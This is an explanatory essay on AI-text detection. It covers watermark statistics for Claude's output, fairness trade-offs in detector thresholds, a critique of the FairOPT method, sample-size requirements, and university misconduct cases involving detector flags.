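The calculation assumes that each token is an independent coin toss, which is false when text repeats. Suppose a person fills 200 tokens by writing the same ten-token slogan 20 times. The marked list depends only on the key and the previous token, so each repetition gives the same result, and the text contains ten independent tosses instead of 200. There is a 17% chance that at least seven of the ten come up marked. Seven would give a count of about 140 and a z of 5.7, which is enough for a test with a nominal false-positive rate of a few in ten million to flag this writer.

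This makes register matter again, since contracts and lab reports repeat themselves more than essays do. The usual remedy is to count each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible keys. Under one fixed key, a writer's favourite phrase may happen to be marked, and it will stay marked in everything they write. Unlike an ordinary detector's errors, the resulting false positives do not tend to fall on formal writers or learners, and a second key would remove most of them.

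Style matters much more for machine text, because a watermark can only affect word choice where the model has more than one plausible option. Suppose two words are possible at each position, exactly one of them is marked, and the program multiplies the odds of the marked word by 7.4. If the two words were equally likely, the marked one now appears 88% of the time, and 200 tokens give an expected z of about 10.8. If the model was 99% sure of one word, the watermark rarely changes which word is chosen. When the likely word is marked at half the positions, marked words make up only about 53% of the text, and the expected z falls to about 1. A watermark test is therefore much better at detecting a watermarked story than a watermarked list of capital cities.

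A shorter text gives weaker evidence of a watermark, just as a smaller sample makes an opinion poll less reliable. In the example above, 67.5% of the tokens were marked. The same share in a 40-token message (27 tokens) gives a z of 2.2, and more than one in a hundred unmarked texts would score at least that high.

In August 2026, Anthropic signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act and began marking Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). The watermark is a secret statistical pattern in Claude's word choices. Anthropic says it survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*).

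Editing weakens the signal gradually. If a person replaces half of the 200 tokens in the example and the rest keep their marks, the expected count drops from 135 to about 118 and z to about 2.5. The opposite case is awkward for a university, because a student who writes an essay and asks Claude to polish it may hand in a text with a clear watermark. The test will correctly show that Claude chose many of the words, but it can't show whose argument they express.

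The biggest limitation of watermarks is that they cover only some machine-written text. A test for Claude's watermark can't detect any other, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, stresses that failing to find a mark doesn't mean a person wrote the text. It may have come from another model, from a version of Claude that predates the watermark, or from a marked answer that somebody rewrote.

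## Thresholds and error rates for different groups of writers

Unlike a watermark test, an ordinary detector has error rates that vary between writers. An institution using one can respond by setting a stricter threshold, using different thresholds for different texts or writers, declining to judge some texts, or requiring other evidence before acting on a flag. Each option has a drawback, usually that more machine text goes undetected or that someone has to collect verified human writing.

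### What a flag means

Suppose that models wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and that a detector catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 90 of 99 flags are right, or 91%. At a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human essays, and only 90 of 135 flags are right, or 67%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. In terms of odds:

odds that a flagged text is machine-written = (machine texts / human texts) × (share of machine texts caught / false positive rate)

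At the 1% rate, this is 1/9 × 90, or 10 to 1. The 1/9 depends on the writers, not on the detector.

### Equal error rates and equal meaning

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and flags 1% of human texts among both history and business students. Its error rates are the same for both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds, the version of measurement invariance that applies to verdicts. If models wrote 5% of the history essays and 20% of the business essays, 83% of flags would be correct in history and 96% in business. A flagged history student would therefore be about four times as likely to be innocent as a flagged business student.

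The university could try to make a flag equally reliable in both subjects. To ensure that 96% of flagged history texts are machine-written while still catching 90% of machine texts, it would have to cut the false positive rate in history to 0.21%. An honest business student would then be almost five times as likely to be falsely flagged as an honest history student, only because other business students use AI more.

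Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of machine text, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, at least one error rate must differ between them. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

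*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. The first of its three conditions is that, within each group, 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are machine-written, and likewise for every other score. The second is that human texts have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that machine texts do too. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of machine text or the scores are perfect.

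The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of a group's machine texts and y that of its human texts. The first condition makes the group's overall average score equal to p:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless detection is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can nearly hold together when detection is nearly perfect. If the detector in the example had a false positive rate of 0.01%, its flags would be right 99.8% of the time in history and 99.96% of the time in business. The conflict therefore matters much less for a detector as accurate as Pangram appears to be.

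When equal false positive rates conflict with equal predictive value, equal false positive rates are the more practical goal. A university can estimate them from essays it knows people wrote, but it can't calculate predictive value without knowing how much each group uses AI. Equal false positive rates also keep an honest student's risk of being flagged from depending on whether other students use AI.

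Which detector looks best can depend on the measure used. In the tidymodels analysis of the 2023 data, GPTZero has the highest AUROC (0.75). Crossplag has the smallest difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers, but its AUROC is only 0.61. OriginalityAI has the second-highest AUROC, but its false positive rates for the two groups differ by 71 percentage points.

### What separate thresholds cost

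As an invented example, suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Native speakers' own texts average 0, learners' own texts average 1, and machine texts average 4 regardless of who submits them.

| Threshold | Native speakers' own texts flagged | Learners' own texts flagged | Machine texts caught, native speakers | Machine texts caught, learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
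| 2.33 for everyone | 1% | 9% | 95% | 95% |
| 2.33 for native speakers, 3.33 for learners | 1% | 1% | 95% | 75% |
| 3.33 for everyone | 0.04% | 1% | 75% | 75% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false positive rates, but a learner who hands in machine text is then about five times as likely to go undetected. A stricter threshold for everyone, such as one chosen to meet a policy cap, protects learners just as well and treats all machine text alike, but the detector then misses a quarter of the machine text. None of the three choices satisfies equalised odds.

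### FairOPT

Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, present an algorithm called FairOPT that searches for separate thresholds automatically. They sorted texts from three benchmarks into 15 groups, combining three ranges of length with five personality traits that another model inferred from the writing. The algorithm works as follows:

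1. Give every group a starting threshold, such as 0.5.
2. For each group, calculate a loss, which is minus the accuracy plus a penalty if F1 is below a minimum.
3. Calculate the loss slightly above and slightly below the current threshold, and move the threshold in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat until the thresholds settle, every group has an accuracy and F1 of at least 0.25, and the share of texts flagged differs by at most 0.2 between groups.

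The method uses fairness only to decide when to stop adjusting the thresholds, so fairness doesn't determine which way they move. The fairness condition compares how many texts the detector flags in each group, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a detector that flags nothing satisfies it perfectly.

Jung and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the scores of one detector, RoBERTa-large, and applied them to nine detectors. For each group, they averaged the false positive and false negative rates, then subtracted the lowest group average from the highest. The table compares a fixed threshold of 0.5 with FairOPT.

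| Detector and texts | Gap between groups | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of nine detectors, all texts | 0.55 → 0.43 | 63.8% → 63.4% | 0.51 → 0.39 |
| Desklib, MAGE texts | 0.43 → 0.49 | 90.7% → 89.0% | 0.91 → 0.88 |
| RoBERTa-large, MAGE texts | 0.54 → 0.39 | 61.0% → 50.6% | 0.43 → 0.07 |
| E5LoRA, MAGE texts | 0.60 → 0.36 | 28.0% → 49.0% | 0.01 → 0.00 |

The paper's abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 0.003%, but it is about 0.3 percentage points. The fall in F1 is more serious. FairOPT's thresholds all lie between 0.97 and 0.998, so many of the detectors flagged very little. A detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 1 in every group, so there is no gap between groups. This probably explains some of the reported improvement.

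E5LoRA's gap shrank the most, but its F1 was zero, meaning it caught no machine text. Its accuracy rose towards 50% because half of the texts were human and it had stopped flagging most of those. Jung and colleagues cite it as an example of improving fairness and accuracy together. For Desklib, the most accurate detector, the average gap over the three benchmarks fell by only 0.003. Thresholds tuned on each detector's own scores might do better.

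Even a better algorithm would require information about which group a writer belongs to. Software can count the characters in a text, but a university would have to ask students about their first language or a disability. Some would prefer not to say, and a student who used AI would have a reason to claim to belong to the group with the more lenient threshold.

Setting separate thresholds for different groups of writers does not change how the detector scores text. If predictable wording raises the score, the language learners who write most predictably will still get most of the false flags among learners. Changing what the score responds to requires retraining the detector, for instance on human-written texts that it tends to mistake for machine output, and usually only the vendor can do that.

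Smirnov found that adjustments can move false flags from one group to another. Calibrating a detector on formal essays by native speakers lowered the false positive rate for those essays from 68% to 42%, but aggressive calibration raised another group's rate to as much as 80%. Smirnov also proved a limit for detectors that rely only on how typical the wording is. If a larger share of formal essays than of informal texts lies above every cut-off, any single cut-off will flag a larger share of the formal essays, and only flagging at random would equalise the rates.

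It is less clear how many detectors this limit applies to. Smirnov compared 56 and found none that both treated formal writers fairly and recognised text from unfamiliar models. However, one had a fairness score of 0.4955 against a cut-off of 0.5, so the result depends on the choice of cut-off. The correlation between the two qualities (−0.85) is better evidence of a trade-off. Smirnov calls the bias a structural property of AI detection, which seems too strong given Pangram's very low false positive rates on academic writing.

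### Thresholds by genre and length

Setting thresholds by genre or length requires no personal information and can help a lot. *READER* (2026) presents a new detector and compares it with older ones. With the best single threshold for all kinds of text, the older detectors were 20 to 40 percentage points less accurate than the new one, and several fell below 50% accuracy on particular kinds of text. With the best threshold for each kind, they were only 5 to 15 points less accurate. The gain would be smaller in practice because the researchers chose these thresholds using the correct answers for the test texts.

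A detector can make errors because its threshold is badly set or because its scores rank texts wrongly, and a new threshold can fix only the first problem. *CrisisFake* (2026) separates the two problems for social media posts about disasters by testing detectors with their published thresholds, where these exist, and again with thresholds set on 6,000 other texts. Binoculars would fail on text from some recent models even with a new threshold, because it ranked human texts as more machine-like than those models' texts.

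The texts used to set a threshold should resemble those the detector will judge. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts gave higher rates on older pages from the web population being studied. A university could run the same check on coursework written before ChatGPT's release, although old assignments may differ from current ones.

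Scores vary more for short texts because they are averaged over fewer words. Suppose a threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for 200-token human texts, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. If tokens contribute independently, scores for 20-token texts vary about 3.2 times as much. The same threshold is then 0.74 standard deviations above the average, and 23% of human texts exceed it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) analyses this effect and proposes reporting "not enough text" when a passage is too short. This prevents false positives on short human texts, but it also leaves short machine texts undetected.

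*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses a method called conformal prediction to set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. In a simple version, a university scores 99 human essays of similar length and uses the highest score as the threshold. A new human essay from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 essays, so it has a 1% chance of scoring highest and being flagged.

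That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 essays the university might have drawn. The true rate for a particular set could easily be 3%. The 1% is also an average over writers, so the rate for learners could be well above 1% if the rate for most other writers were below 1%.

### How much data a fairness claim needs

If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays could therefore have a rate as high as about 3.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires about 3,000 human-written texts with no flags.

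*NormDetect* (2026) applies this reasoning to websites with several sections, such as news, reviews and recipes. It sets one threshold to flag 0.1% of human texts overall, then checks each section separately. A detector passes only if the upper confidence limit for its false positive rate is at most 1% in every section. Even with no false flags, a section needs at least 299 human texts to pass.

Comparing two groups takes far more human texts. The table shows how many each group needs for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one group's false positive rate is double the other's.

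| False positive rates in the two groups | Human texts needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

At the lowest rates, however, even a doubled rate harms few people.

Setting a separate threshold for each group multiplies the data needed, because each threshold requires its own large sample. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 30,925 abstracts to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate. About 309 of them score above the threshold, so the true rate is known to within roughly 0.1 percentage points. With 300 abstracts, only three would score above it, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. FairOPT's 15 groups averaged about 320 test texts each, half of them human-written. With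 groups this small, the error rates of the best and worst groups would differ noticeably by chance even if the detector treated all groups alike.

Texts from one source often resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent texts. When trained without news, Kirichenko's classifier flagged 4.1% of 392 human texts, with a confidence interval of 1.5% to 8.9%. If the texts were independent, the interval would be about 2.4% to 6.5%.

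### Accuracy and bias in scholarly publishing

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, a 2025 study in PeerJ Computer Science, shows how small samples complicate such comparisons. It uses 72 journal abstracts from 2021 or earlier. Authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries wrote half, and authors in countries where most people don't speak English wrote the rest. ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental each wrote new abstracts from the titles and also edited the originals for clarity.

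GPTZero flagged none of the originals, ZeroGPT flagged 17%, and a website called DetectGPT flagged 32%. GPTZero's underlying false positive rate could still be as high as 4% overall and 8% in either group of authors.

At least one tool flagged 44% of the originals, but two tools agreed on only 4%. Requiring agreement can therefore cut false flags sharply when detectors make different mistakes, though more machine text will go undetected. This requirement helps less when the detectors share a bias.

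The study's main evidence of bias comes from the improved abstracts. GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native authors'. Its average score was also higher for non-native authors (45% compared with 31%, p = 0.036), while the other two tools showed no significant difference. The p-value is probably too low, because each original abstract appears twice, once for each model. The models may also have changed more of the non-native authors' wording, in which case a higher score would be partly correct.

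The study tested three tools, which is too few to establish the trade-off it reports, in which the most accurate tool is also the most biased. Its figures for GPTZero also conflict, because the overall false negative rate is 2.8% but the rates for the two equal groups of authors are 2.8% and 8.3%. The finding is still relevant to journals that let authors polish their English with AI, because permitted editing can produce a high score.

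### Evidence beyond the score

According to HEPI, some universities have switched off AI detection, including Curtin University in January 2026. This removes the software's errors, but staff then have to rely on their own suspicions, and people who seldom use language models are poor at recognising AI text. HEPI recommends oral examinations and staged submissions instead, which take more staff time.

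The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, doesn't tell universities to stop using detectors, but its July 2025 guidance, *Casework note*, puts the burden of proving misconduct on them. The university should give the student all the evidence, including the detector's report, and identify which part of the work looks AI-generated. Decision-makers should understand the software's limitations and weigh its result against other evidence, such as notes, drafts and an oral examination on the work's content. They should also consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against the writing style of disabled students or those whose first language isn't English. The guidance sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't require universities to test detectors on different groups.

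A panel can go wrong even when it looks beyond the score. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an example, the partly upheld complaint that HEPI discusses. The university claimed the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The panel had also failed to consider drafts, although its own procedures required it to. The OIA did accept a separate finding that the student had colluded with someone else.

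Another summary with the same title concerns an autistic student whose university had already cleared an earlier essay that the software flagged. When a second essay was flagged, the student argued that the software was biased against their writing style. The university gave the essay a mark of zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the panel had not properly considered the student's plans for the essay and had not shared some of the evidence it relied on. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. If false flags occurred independently at a rate of 1%, the chance of two in a row would be one in 10,000. But if the student's style caused the first flag, a second would be much more likely and would add little evidence of AI use.
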